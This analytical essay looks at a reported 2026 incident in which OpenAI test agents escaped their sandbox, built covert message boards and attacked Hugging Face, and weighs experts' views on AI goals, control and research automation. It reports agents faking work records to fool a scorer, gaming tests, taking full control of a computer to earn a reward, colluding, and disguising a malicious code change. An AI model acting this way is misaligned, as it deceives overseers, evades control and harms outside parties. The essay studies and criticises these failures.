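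The agents also showed little interest in Hugging Face for its own sake. One that had been directing much of the work hoped Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, described an agent he had studied in much the same way. According to Fortune, he thought it "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

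OpenAI's later experiments also give LeCun some support. When the company ran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. The results, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that a company can prevent much of this behaviour. But the agents in July had also received a clear rule, that only the named weakness counted, and they made an enormous effort to get round it.

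### What survived the first shutdown

When OpenAI's engineers shut down the agents' first way of communicating, they ran something like the blocked-route test for goals without meaning to.

The agents first tried to communicate in May. During a training run, an agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By early July, they were sending so much through the software service that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, replaced it with a copy without the messages, and restricted what agents could do with it. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next afternoon agents had found another way to leave messages.

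These new agents had no memory of the old board. But the research model had done some of its training during the weeks when earlier agents were using such boards, and OpenAI says that training reinforced this behaviour. It also reinforced other unauthorised behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the computer, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the model's training runs.

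The model seems to have learned to look for unofficial ways to get a tool or file it lacks. Nobody assigned it that aim, so it counts as a goal of the model's own, though a weak one, because the agents sought help and access only to get through their tasks. The behavior was more than a fixed habit, since the agents found a new method when OpenAI blocked the old one.

The agents' aim of passing by deception also differs from the goal OpenAI gave them. An agent trying to use a certain weakness can only report that it can't be done once it finds this out, while an agent trying to get a passing score can still look for other ways to pass. Many of the agents behaved as if the score was what counted, as one would expect after training that had rewarded reward hacking.

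### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain even as an attempt to pass. On the message board, they asked for volunteers to run experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task but might help everyone else. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that agreed to risk crashing its computer in an experiment. Its record ends right afterward, and the other agents warned one another not to repeat the experiment.

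Simple arithmetic shows why these cases matter. Let p be an agent's chance of passing its own task. If it sacrifices the task, the information it provides will raise each of n other agents' chances by q. An agent that steers only towards its own pass gains nothing from the sacrifice and loses p, so it should refuse unless p is zero. An agent that steers towards as many passes as possible should agree whenever

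n × q > p.

If an agent has a 5% chance of passing and its sacrifice would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, the sacrifice would on average lose 0.05 passes and add three. The agent's decision is therefore some evidence of which outcome it is steering towards.

The volunteers often had little to lose. Many had already seen their flag and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. One agent that had promised to help tried to delay by two hours. Another reminded it that its own score was already lost and that the information would "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining time, but that going ahead was the fairer choice. The investigators couldn't confirm that it did. A third agent, which had a great deal of time left, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

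Not every agent put the group first. The agent that invented a way to send back information about the scorer later removed it, because it calculated that leaving it in place could make it fail the test. At least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it judged the attack malicious.

The cooperation could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents when it gives them a tool for doing so, and the agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. In that case, they were following orders from one another, not from a person. Wijk and colleagues say that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more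 than 90% quickly took part.

These sacrifices count against the popular fear that AI agents will have a strong drive to survive, since an agent with that drive would be unlikely to accept what the other agents called "permadeath". They are still consistent with instrumental convergence, because the volunteers had concluded that carrying on would no longer help them.

### Bengio's wake-up call

Bengio took the incident far more seriously than LeCun did. In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Indian Express, he called it "deeply concerning" and said that agents were willing to cheat and deceive to reach misaligned and unintended goals. He wrote that controlled tests had been showing this for months and that it had now happened in the real world.

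The evidence supports most of this. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% faked small parts of them. The reasons the agents gave always mentioned the automatic scorer and never the people at OpenAI. That is a little reassuring, but a method that fools a scorer may also fool a person who reads the same record. At Hugging Face, one agent used a stolen login to propose a malicious code change and gave it a harmless-sounding description.

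The incident is also less open to the criticism that Summerfield and colleagues made of earlier experiments, because no researcher had set out to make the agents misbehave and the victim was a real company. But the conditions were still unusual. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, removed safeguards, unknowingly set many of them impossible tasks, and let some run for days. The incident gives Bengio good evidence that agents can go badly wrong under such conditions, but less evidence about how often they would do so in everyday tasks such as booking flights.

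The investigation also didn't examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. A reader suggested, as a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do that.

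On that explanation, Bengio and LeCun are both partly right. LeCun can say that the agents were trying to pass the test throughout, and Bengio can say that this led them to pursue things that nobody wanted and that they recognised as out of bounds. An assigned goal was enough to lead to all of these actions, without any hatred of people or wish for freedom.

### Whose fault was it?

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objected to Bengio's language. She wrote that it was a category error to blame a reckless agent when an organisation had designed it and failed to contain it. In her view, an artefact has no purposes independent of the specification, incentives and testing that its developers chose, and deceptive behaviour is evidence of a developer's poor safety work, not of "an emergent will by the software".

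Dignum uses Andreessen's phrase to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. She fears that talk of what an agent wants will let companies present a business decision as a technical accident. She wants companies to be required to test models before release and report incidents, and to be liable for harm they could have foreseen.

OpenAI's own report contains plenty of evidence for her view. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents using the software service as a message board. The employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident.

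But the company can be to blame even if the agents had goals. If a farmer leaves a gate open and his dog kills a neighbour's sheep, the farmer has to pay. He also needs to know that the dog chases sheep so he can build a high enough fence. Similarly, engineers who expected the agents to keep looking for each other would have been better prepared for July 8 than engineers who thought they had fixed a fault in one piece of software.

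This is consistent with Dignum's wording, because she denies that software has purposes *independent* of its incentives and testing. Training had rewarded the agents for seeking unofficial help, so this behaviour did depend on their incentives. But OpenAI hadn't chosen it as a purpose, and the company learned how far it had spread only when it reviewed its records. A law that requires companies to test their models also has to specify what to test for, and one sensible answer is what a model steers towards when its task can't be done.

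### Rogue spreadsheets

On October 26, Andreessen (2026) wrote in *Let Chaos Reign, and Then Rein In Chaos* that "rogue spreadsheets" once created "a very similar challenge" to today's "rogue agents". In the 1980s, employees filled spreadsheets with undocumented formulas and errors that nobody else could check. Companies continued to use spreadsheets, but they set rules about who could see which data, locked important cells, kept old versions and audited the results. Andreessen thinks agents need a "habitat" with similar controls, and he was writing to promote one that the software company Replit had just launched.

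This is sound advice for an office manager. Andreessen quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, complaining that companies let agents use whatever logins somebody has given them, and that nobody can see what the agents did. Better control of logins would also have helped in July, because OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login to the service on which they built their message boards.

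The comparison fails when a rule gets in the way. If a manager locks a cell, the spreadsheet doesn't look for another way to change the number, though an employee might. The rogues in Andreessen's history are mostly people, such as staff who wanted a personal computer so badly that they told the purchasing department they were buying an oscilloscope or a desk. In July, the agents themselves looked for ways around the rules, and no employee had wanted them to.

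OpenAI had also built a habitat of sorts. It had limited what the agents could reach, monitored the network and kept records. The agents got past the limits and tried to falsify the records, and the alarms they set off didn't lead OpenAI to stop the test. A habitat for agents has to work even when the agents are searching it for gaps, whereas an audit of a bad spreadsheet works because the spreadsheet does nothing to mislead the auditor.

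### How LeCun can have "zero concerns"

LeCun's calm is harder to understand than Andreessen's. In February, LeCun called language models intrinsically unsafe because they had no objectives. In October, he said that agents built on such models were doing exactly what people had asked. A machine that reliably did what people asked would be close to the kind he wants to build.

The July record fits LeCun's February conclusion better than the reason he gave for it. The agents worked for days to pass a test and changed methods whenever one failed, so they had objectives in the functional sense. They lacked anything like his guardrails. The rule against other methods was a sentence in their instructions, and no separate part of the system checked each plan against it. LeCun could have cited the incident as a good argument for his own design.

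LeCun may mean that unsafe systems are no cause for concern while people can contain them. But if his lack of concern depends on containment, it would be odd for him to remain unconcerned after an escape because the sandbox had been badly built. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported his confidence that people were "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in sandboxes, but three years later the system escaped from the sandbox during the test.

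Better sandboxes would help, and OpenAI is building them. But the agents got out by finding faults that nobody had known about, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once. If each agent had only a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and their chances were independent, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would succeed. The agents shared a message board, so one that succeeded could tell all the others how. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

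LeCun is also calm because he thinks today's AI is too weak to be a serious threat. At an event in Seoul on October 12, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He may well be right about that. But he made an exception for mathematics and software development, where he thought AI did more than reproduce human knowledge, and the agents needed only skill with software to get into Hugging Face.

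He also said in Seoul that companies can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, the method he had rejected in 2024 in favour of safety by design. Fine-tuning may stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, but the danger in July came from what agents did over several days, mostly in steps that no one had foreseen.

OpenAI's sandboxes also can't explain similar behaviour elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and they cite an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute about unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cybersecurity tests. This makes it less likely that one company's carelessness explains the July incident, although different companies may train their models similarly and so produce similar faults.

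In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release is the sort of restraint Dignum wants from companies, and it shows that they can act on a warning before anyone gets hurt. But a stronger sandbox wouldn't have made the model ready for the public. Customers give an agent access to their email, files and accounts so that it can work there, and rely on it to leave alone whatever they haven't asked it to touch.

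## Do forecasts of AI scientists and AI workers fit the picture of a tool?

Andreessen expects people to hand over much more to AI than their email and files. On Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026, he described the programmer of the future as "overseeing an org chart of bots" that number in the thousands, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. He expected "armies" of AI workers to start in coding and spread to writing, medicine and law. He said a human designer gets annoyed when a client rejects weeks of work, but a bot apologises and tries again, doesn't get drunk or sick, and "never files HR complaints".

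Andreessen and Rogan also discussed AI as "cognitive augmentation", which gives one person abilities that used to take a team of experts. Both descriptions may suit the programmer, who can do far more with thousands of bots than without them. But a person chooses what a tool does, and nobody can choose the actions of thousands of bots. Someone with 3,000 bots would have less than ten seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

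### What Andreessen's firm has paid for

In September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz led a $300 million founding round for Periodic Labs, a company that wants to automate research in physics and chemistry. Midha (2025) wrote in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that the company was building "AI scientists and the autonomous laboratories for them to control". The AI predicts how a material will behave, robots mix and heat the powders, and the result shows the AI whether its prediction was right. Midha said that the slow pace of "human-led experimentation" had been the bottleneck and that Periodic would remove it.

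Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* quotes Liam Fedus, a co-founder of Periodic, as writing that its laboratories "give our AI scientists the tools to act". In his description, the furnace is a tool that the AI uses. ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research* relays a *New York Times* report that Periodic's researchers will organise and guide the experiments at first, in the hope that the AI learns to run similar ones by itself.

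The firm has also invested in automating AI research. In June 2026, it led the first funding round for Mirendil, which trains models to do that research. In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) wrote that the system should "make more and more progress without human intervention". They said its training data had to cover the whole cycle of research, from proposing experiments to "deciding what to try next". Fortune reported in March that the firm was also backing Deeptune, which builds "training gyms" for AI agents.

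Andreessen himself announced an investment in Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin. In *Investing in Cognition*, Andreessen (2026) wrote that Devin's share of the company's production code had risen from 13% to more than 90% in a year, and that an engineer would become the "CTO of a fleet of agents". Bessemer, another investor, explained in *Devin’s next commit* that you hand Devin a task as you would to your team, and come back later for the finished work.

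In the October post that compared rogue agents to rogue spreadsheets, Andreessen promoted Replit's idea of the "self-driving company". Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself* describes this as a company that can increasingly operate without people's direction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, doesn't want to remove people altogether. "People still choose the destination," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the podcast The AI Daily Brief. But a driverless taxi is an agent even though its passenger chooses the destination.

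Andreessen's firm values AI agents because they choose and carry out actions to reach a goal. An agent without goals in this functional sense would be useless to customers. Andreessen can consistently fund agents and believe that they are safe, but he can't base that belief on AI having no such goals.

### LeCun's staff of research assistants

LeCun's forecast is more modest. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), published in *Daedalus*, James Manyika, who runs research at Google, interviewed LeCun about whether AI will make scientific discoveries by itself. LeCun expected AI to be "a tool for a long time", working as "a staff of diligent research assistants". Even if the assistants were better than people at research, he said, "we will still be their boss" and tell them what to work on.

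He compared this to the relationship between a PhD student and an advisor, except that an advisor wants the student to become autonomous eventually. But in his example, even a new student has a good deal of freedom. The advisor says there may be something interesting in a certain area and asks the student to come back with it. The student has to decide what to read, which experiments to try, and what counts as interesting.

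Manyika asked whether a human boss would hold back AI assistants. LeCun didn't think so, because students sometimes have ideas their advisor hadn't considered. He added that managers who influence their scientists too much get only the results they expected, and that breakthroughs require "a very long leash". Manyika then asked whether people should one day "hire" the best AI systems, point them in a direction and get out of the way.

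LeCun replied that this would make sense only if researchers had already found all the main ideas in AI, which he doesn't believe. His reply is about today's AI, and it doesn't settle how much freedom people should give the assistants he hopes to build once researchers find the missing ideas. If giving AI a lot of freedom produces breakthroughs, people who want them have a reason to give up much of the control that LeCun says they will keep.

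He also thinks future AI should be curious. When it can't predict what an action will do, it should try the action, watch the result and correct its model of the world, much as babies drop toys from a highchair to see them fall. This is a sensible way to build a scientist, and it also means the AI will look for information that nobody specifically asked for.

### A month in the laboratory

A small project helps show which decisions a scientist's boss makes. Suppose a tableware company wants a bright red glaze that contains no cadmium and survives a thousand washes. It gives an AI scientist a month, £20,000 and a laboratory where robots mix the ingredients and run a kiln. Each firing tests one recipe and takes four hours, so the kiln can test 180 recipes in 30 days.

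If a recipe uses four of 12 possible ingredients and one of five temperatures, there are 495 × 5 = 2,475 combinations, and the kiln can test only about 7% of them. With a tool, a chemist would look at a ranked list and choose each firing herself. She works 22 days that month and can start three firings a day, so she would choose at most 66. She could line up more before going home, but those choices couldn't take account of overnight results. Midha wants to remove this bottleneck, which requires letting the AI choose.

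| Stage of the project | What the chemist decides if she uses a tool | What an AI scientist must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–2: planning | Which recipes from the tool's list to test | Which part of the problem to tackle first, and which recipes to test |
| Days 3–12: the first 60 glazes come out brown | Whether to change the approach or give up | Whether the recipes, the kiln or its own theory is at fault, and what to try next |
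| Day 13: the kiln's thermometer is too crude | Whether to buy a better one | What to order, how much to spend, and whether to ask for another laboratory's kiln |
| Day 19: a recipe containing lead comes out perfectly red | Whether the company can use it | Whether the instructions allow lead, and whether to ask |
| Day 30: the deadline | Whether the glaze is good enough | Whether to report success, report failure or ask for more time |

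An AI that stopped at the first brown glaze would be of little use, so a useful one needs a goal in the functional sense. It also needs money, equipment and access, which are the usual examples of instrumental goals. Ordering a thermometer is harmless, but the company never told the AI to order one, and the same kind of reasoning could lead it to borrow a kiln that another team needs.

The lead is more dangerous. The company ruled out cadmium and forgot to mention lead. Any chemist would still reject the recipe, because people eat off plates. The AI might reject it too, since today's models know a lot about what people usually mean. But if it has learned to pass whatever test it is given, it might report the recipe as a success.

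Programmers have already seen agents do the equivalent. *Knowing When to Stop* (Li, 2026) describes a benchmark on which leading agents routinely passed the tests they could see, then failed hidden tests that used the same features together. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler", a program meant to translate other programs, had memorised the test inputs. Li, who works at Andreessen's firm, favours letting agents find work, check it and decide what to do next, but she warns that such a loop is only as good as whatever checks the work.

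The AI could also ask the chemist about the lead. A simple rule is to ask whenever

p × L > c

where p is the chance that she would object, L is the loss if the AI goes ahead anyway, and c is the cost of interrupting her. If an interruption costs £50 and a recall of poisonous plates would cost £500,000, the AI should ask even if the chance that she would object is only slightly above one in 10,000. But the AI has to estimate p itself. If it has learned to treat cadmium as the only danger, it will put p at almost zero and carry on. The chemist will never hear the question, even though she could have answered it in a second.

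### How far research automation has come

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, counting a day as eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. In eWeek's reading, people still decide what to do, and agents carry out limited parts of it.

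OpenAI's other figures mostly support that reading. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Agents did more of each between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which makes planning look small because an agent can decide to abandon a line of research in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code for the next one.

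Even on shorter jobs, the agents often needed human help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A month of full-time work contains about 27 stretches of six hours. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of getting through each stretch without help, it would get through the whole month alone about once in 134 million attempts. This estimate is too pessimistic, because people sometimes intervene only when they have changed their minds, and agents are improving. Still, the tableware company couldn't expect this intern to work alone for a month.

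Anthropic published its own figures on September 17, rating its AI research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least AL3, where the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction.

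Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an AI at that level would identify a problem, decide what work it required, and then develop, test and deploy a solution without people. An AL4 scientist could take charge of the search for a red glaze, while an AL5 scientist could also notice that customers want red plates and start the project before anyone at the company had thought of it.

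Models seem to be getting better at some of the choices that people still make. gentic.news, summarising figures Anthropic released in June, reports a comparison of how models and people chose the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. But choosing the next step is a narrower task than choosing the project, and gentic.news lists judging which problems matter among the advantages people still have.

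Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. It reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. Reproducing a paper is useful preparation for research, but somebody has already found the answer, whereas a researcher looking for a red glaze doesn't know in advance which glaze will be red, or whether any of them will be.

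### How much should we trust the companies' numbers?

OpenAI and Anthropic produced nearly all of these figures, which describe models they sell. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Anthropic based its index on internal records, including Slack messages. Neither method is unreasonable, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. But outsiders can't check the records or see how the results would change if someone else did the rating.

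METR (2026) reviewed an earlier attempt of this kind, the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

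Anthropic has since said that it will bring in independent evaluators, who could test its newer figures. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both urged a slower pace of AI development in the days before Anthropic published those figures. Their calls suggest that they take the trend seriously, but don't make the figures more accurate.

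### Could the autonomy be mostly advertising?

The forecasts could fit the idea of a tool if investors and companies exaggerate how much agents can do alone. Andreessen himself gave some evidence for this when he told Rogan that programmers were working longer hours than ever because they couldn't keep their 20 coding agents working while they slept. This suggests that the agents need closer supervision than good employees usually do.

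Anish Acharya, a partner at Andreessen's firm, makes the case more directly in 凤凰网's *a16z合伙人深度访谈* (2026), the transcript of a podcast interview on a Chinese news site. He describes a chain of agents that receives a bug report, reproduces the bug, writes a fix and reviews it. If the risk is low, the chain releases the fix and emails the customer, perhaps within five minutes of the report. If the risk is high, a person decides. Acharya says AI can automate the climb but can't choose the next hill, and he doesn't think most of an organisation's work can become fully autonomous.

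This is well supported as a description of 2026, and more accurate than talk of armies, but it may not last. 凤凰网 gives Acharya's example of Kavak, a company that sells used cars in Mexico and gives its customers an AI agent. When the agent can't handle a problem, it calls a person, and Kavak records the conversation for later training. Each call for help may make the next one less likely. Acharya also imagines that chains of agents will one day tell a chief executive that the company needs a different strategy, which comes close to suggesting the company's next goal.

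LeCun can say that companies exaggerate what language models can do, since he has said so for years. That argument would be more awkward for Andreessen, because he and his partners have helped promote those abilities, and their investments will earn the most if agents need less and less help.

A larger problem for both men is that choosing promising projects is intellectual work, so an AI that still needed people to do it wouldn't be a superintelligence yet. The limits of today's agents are therefore a reason to think that superintelligence hasn't arrived, but they give no reason to think it would be a tool when it did.

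### Is superintelligence too far away to worry about?

LeCun could also say that the assistants he has in mind won't exist for a long time. He told Manyika that AI needs a few more conceptual breakthroughs, and in June he told an audience in Paris that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", as Observer reported. This fits what he says about risk. If nobody knows how to build AI that can plan well, people have time to build it carefully.

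But he doesn't rule out superintelligence. He told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, including science. According to Observer, he hopes his company's systems will plan, reason and "perhaps" reach human intelligence. The delay gives him time to work on guardrails, but he would still need them as a reason to expect those systems to stay under control.

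The delay also depends on his doubts about language models. In the interview with LeCun and Manyika, he says that a pure language model doesn't search for a solution, which he considers essential to intelligence. He grants that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. On this point, then, today's systems differ in degree from the ones he wants, and engineers might close part of the gap without adopting his design.

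Andreessen can't easily argue that superintelligence is far off, since he thinks human-level AI has already arrived. His reason for calm, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), is that utopians and doomers both expect change too quickly because they forget the messy reality of eight billion people.

Acharya makes a similar argument. When he went back to the small town where he grew up, he found life there hadn't changed much. He also doubts that a data centre full of PhDs would make a pizza chain grow exponentially, because most businesses aren't limited by intelligence.

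These arguments are good reasons not to expect the whole economy to change overnight, but weaker reasons not to expect an accident, because an agent can do harm in the first company that gives it access, however slowly the others follow. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could do so without slower industries having adopted AI.

Slow adoption also weakens Andreessen's argument for developing AI quickly. If hospitals and carmakers take years to make use of each new model, a pause in building more capable ones would lead to fewer deaths than he suggests, because they would still be learning to use the models they already had.

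### Could people assign all the goals?

LeCun's best answer is that an AI scientist can be very capable and still have only the goals that people give it. He expects people to choose what AI works on "because ultimately, we use these tools to help ourselves as a species or society". OpenAI similarly says that people still set the priorities in its own laboratory and judge which results to pursue.

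This removes the apparent contradiction in LeCun's forecast. An assistant that carries out other people's projects can be smarter than they are, just as a chess engine can beat its user. But the tableware company gave its AI only one goal, a red glaze without cadmium that survives a thousand washes. The AI had to come up with every goal in the right-hand column of the table, and the company's safety depended on those goals being acceptable too. LeCun proposes to handle this with guardrails that check each step, and these would have to include one against lead.

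Andreessen could give the same answer only if he stopped saying that AI has no goals and said instead that it has only the goals people assign to it. He could then no longer dismiss the fear of losing control as a category error, because an AI can pursue assigned goals in ways nobody wanted. He would also need evidence that companies can assign goals well enough and notice when agents go wrong. In October he praised an agent "habitat" with controls on what agents can access. That is a step in that direction, but he has presented it as advice to businesses rather than as a correction to his earlier argument.

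The competitive pressure Branwen described adds to the difficulty. If Mirendil's customers can choose between a system that waits for approval and one that keeps working overnight without it, many will choose the second. They will still assign the main goal, but the AI will choose more of the subgoals.

### What makes someone the boss?

Employers already manage people who are smarter than they are. A hospital administrator may know nothing about surgery, but the surgeons operate on the right patients and follow the hospital's rules, even though they have goals of their own, such as paying a mortgage. So neither great ability nor private goals necessarily make a worker uncontrollable. This is a more persuasive reason not to worry than the claim that AI will have no goals, and LeCun appeals to it when he says how good it is to work with people who are smarter than you.

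But administrators rely on more than instructions to keep surgeons in line. Surgeons need their salaries and licences, and they can go to prison. Most of them also want their patients to live. Economists call it the principal-agent problem when a worker's interests differ from an employer's, and much of what companies do, from bonuses to audits, is meant to reduce it. An AI worker doesn't need a salary, and no court can send it to prison. Its owner can switch it off, but an AI that plans well might foresee that and try to prevent it.

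Employees also protect their bosses by objecting. An accountant who refuses to hide a loss may save the company, and a nurse who complains about a blocked fire exit may save patients' lives. Andreessen praises bots because they never complain, but a manager who hears no complaints learns less about what is going wrong. Engineers can train an AI to object to harmful instructions, which would make it a little more like the employees Andreessen finds tiresome. At least one agent in July did refuse to join the attack.

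The comparison is even weaker when there are many bots. A manager who takes five minutes to answer each question can answer 96 in an eight-hour day, so each of 1,000 bots would get an answer about twice a month. Copies of the same model may also all make the same mistake at once, which human employees are less likely to do.

Companies can use software to do most of the supervising, as Anthropic does. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any time. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked all their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most urgent.

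This is far better than no supervision, and no team of people could read everything that 30,000 agents do. But people see only the one transcript in 2,000 that software flags. If the monitors and the agents run on similar models, they may also have similar blind spots. Raj reports Anthropic's own warning that AI's growing role in building AI could make the systems harder for people to understand or control.

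LeCun may be right that people will still be the boss, in that they will choose the projects and own the results. The chemist who returns after a month to a perfect red plate is the boss in that sense, but she will find the lead only if she thinks to test for it.
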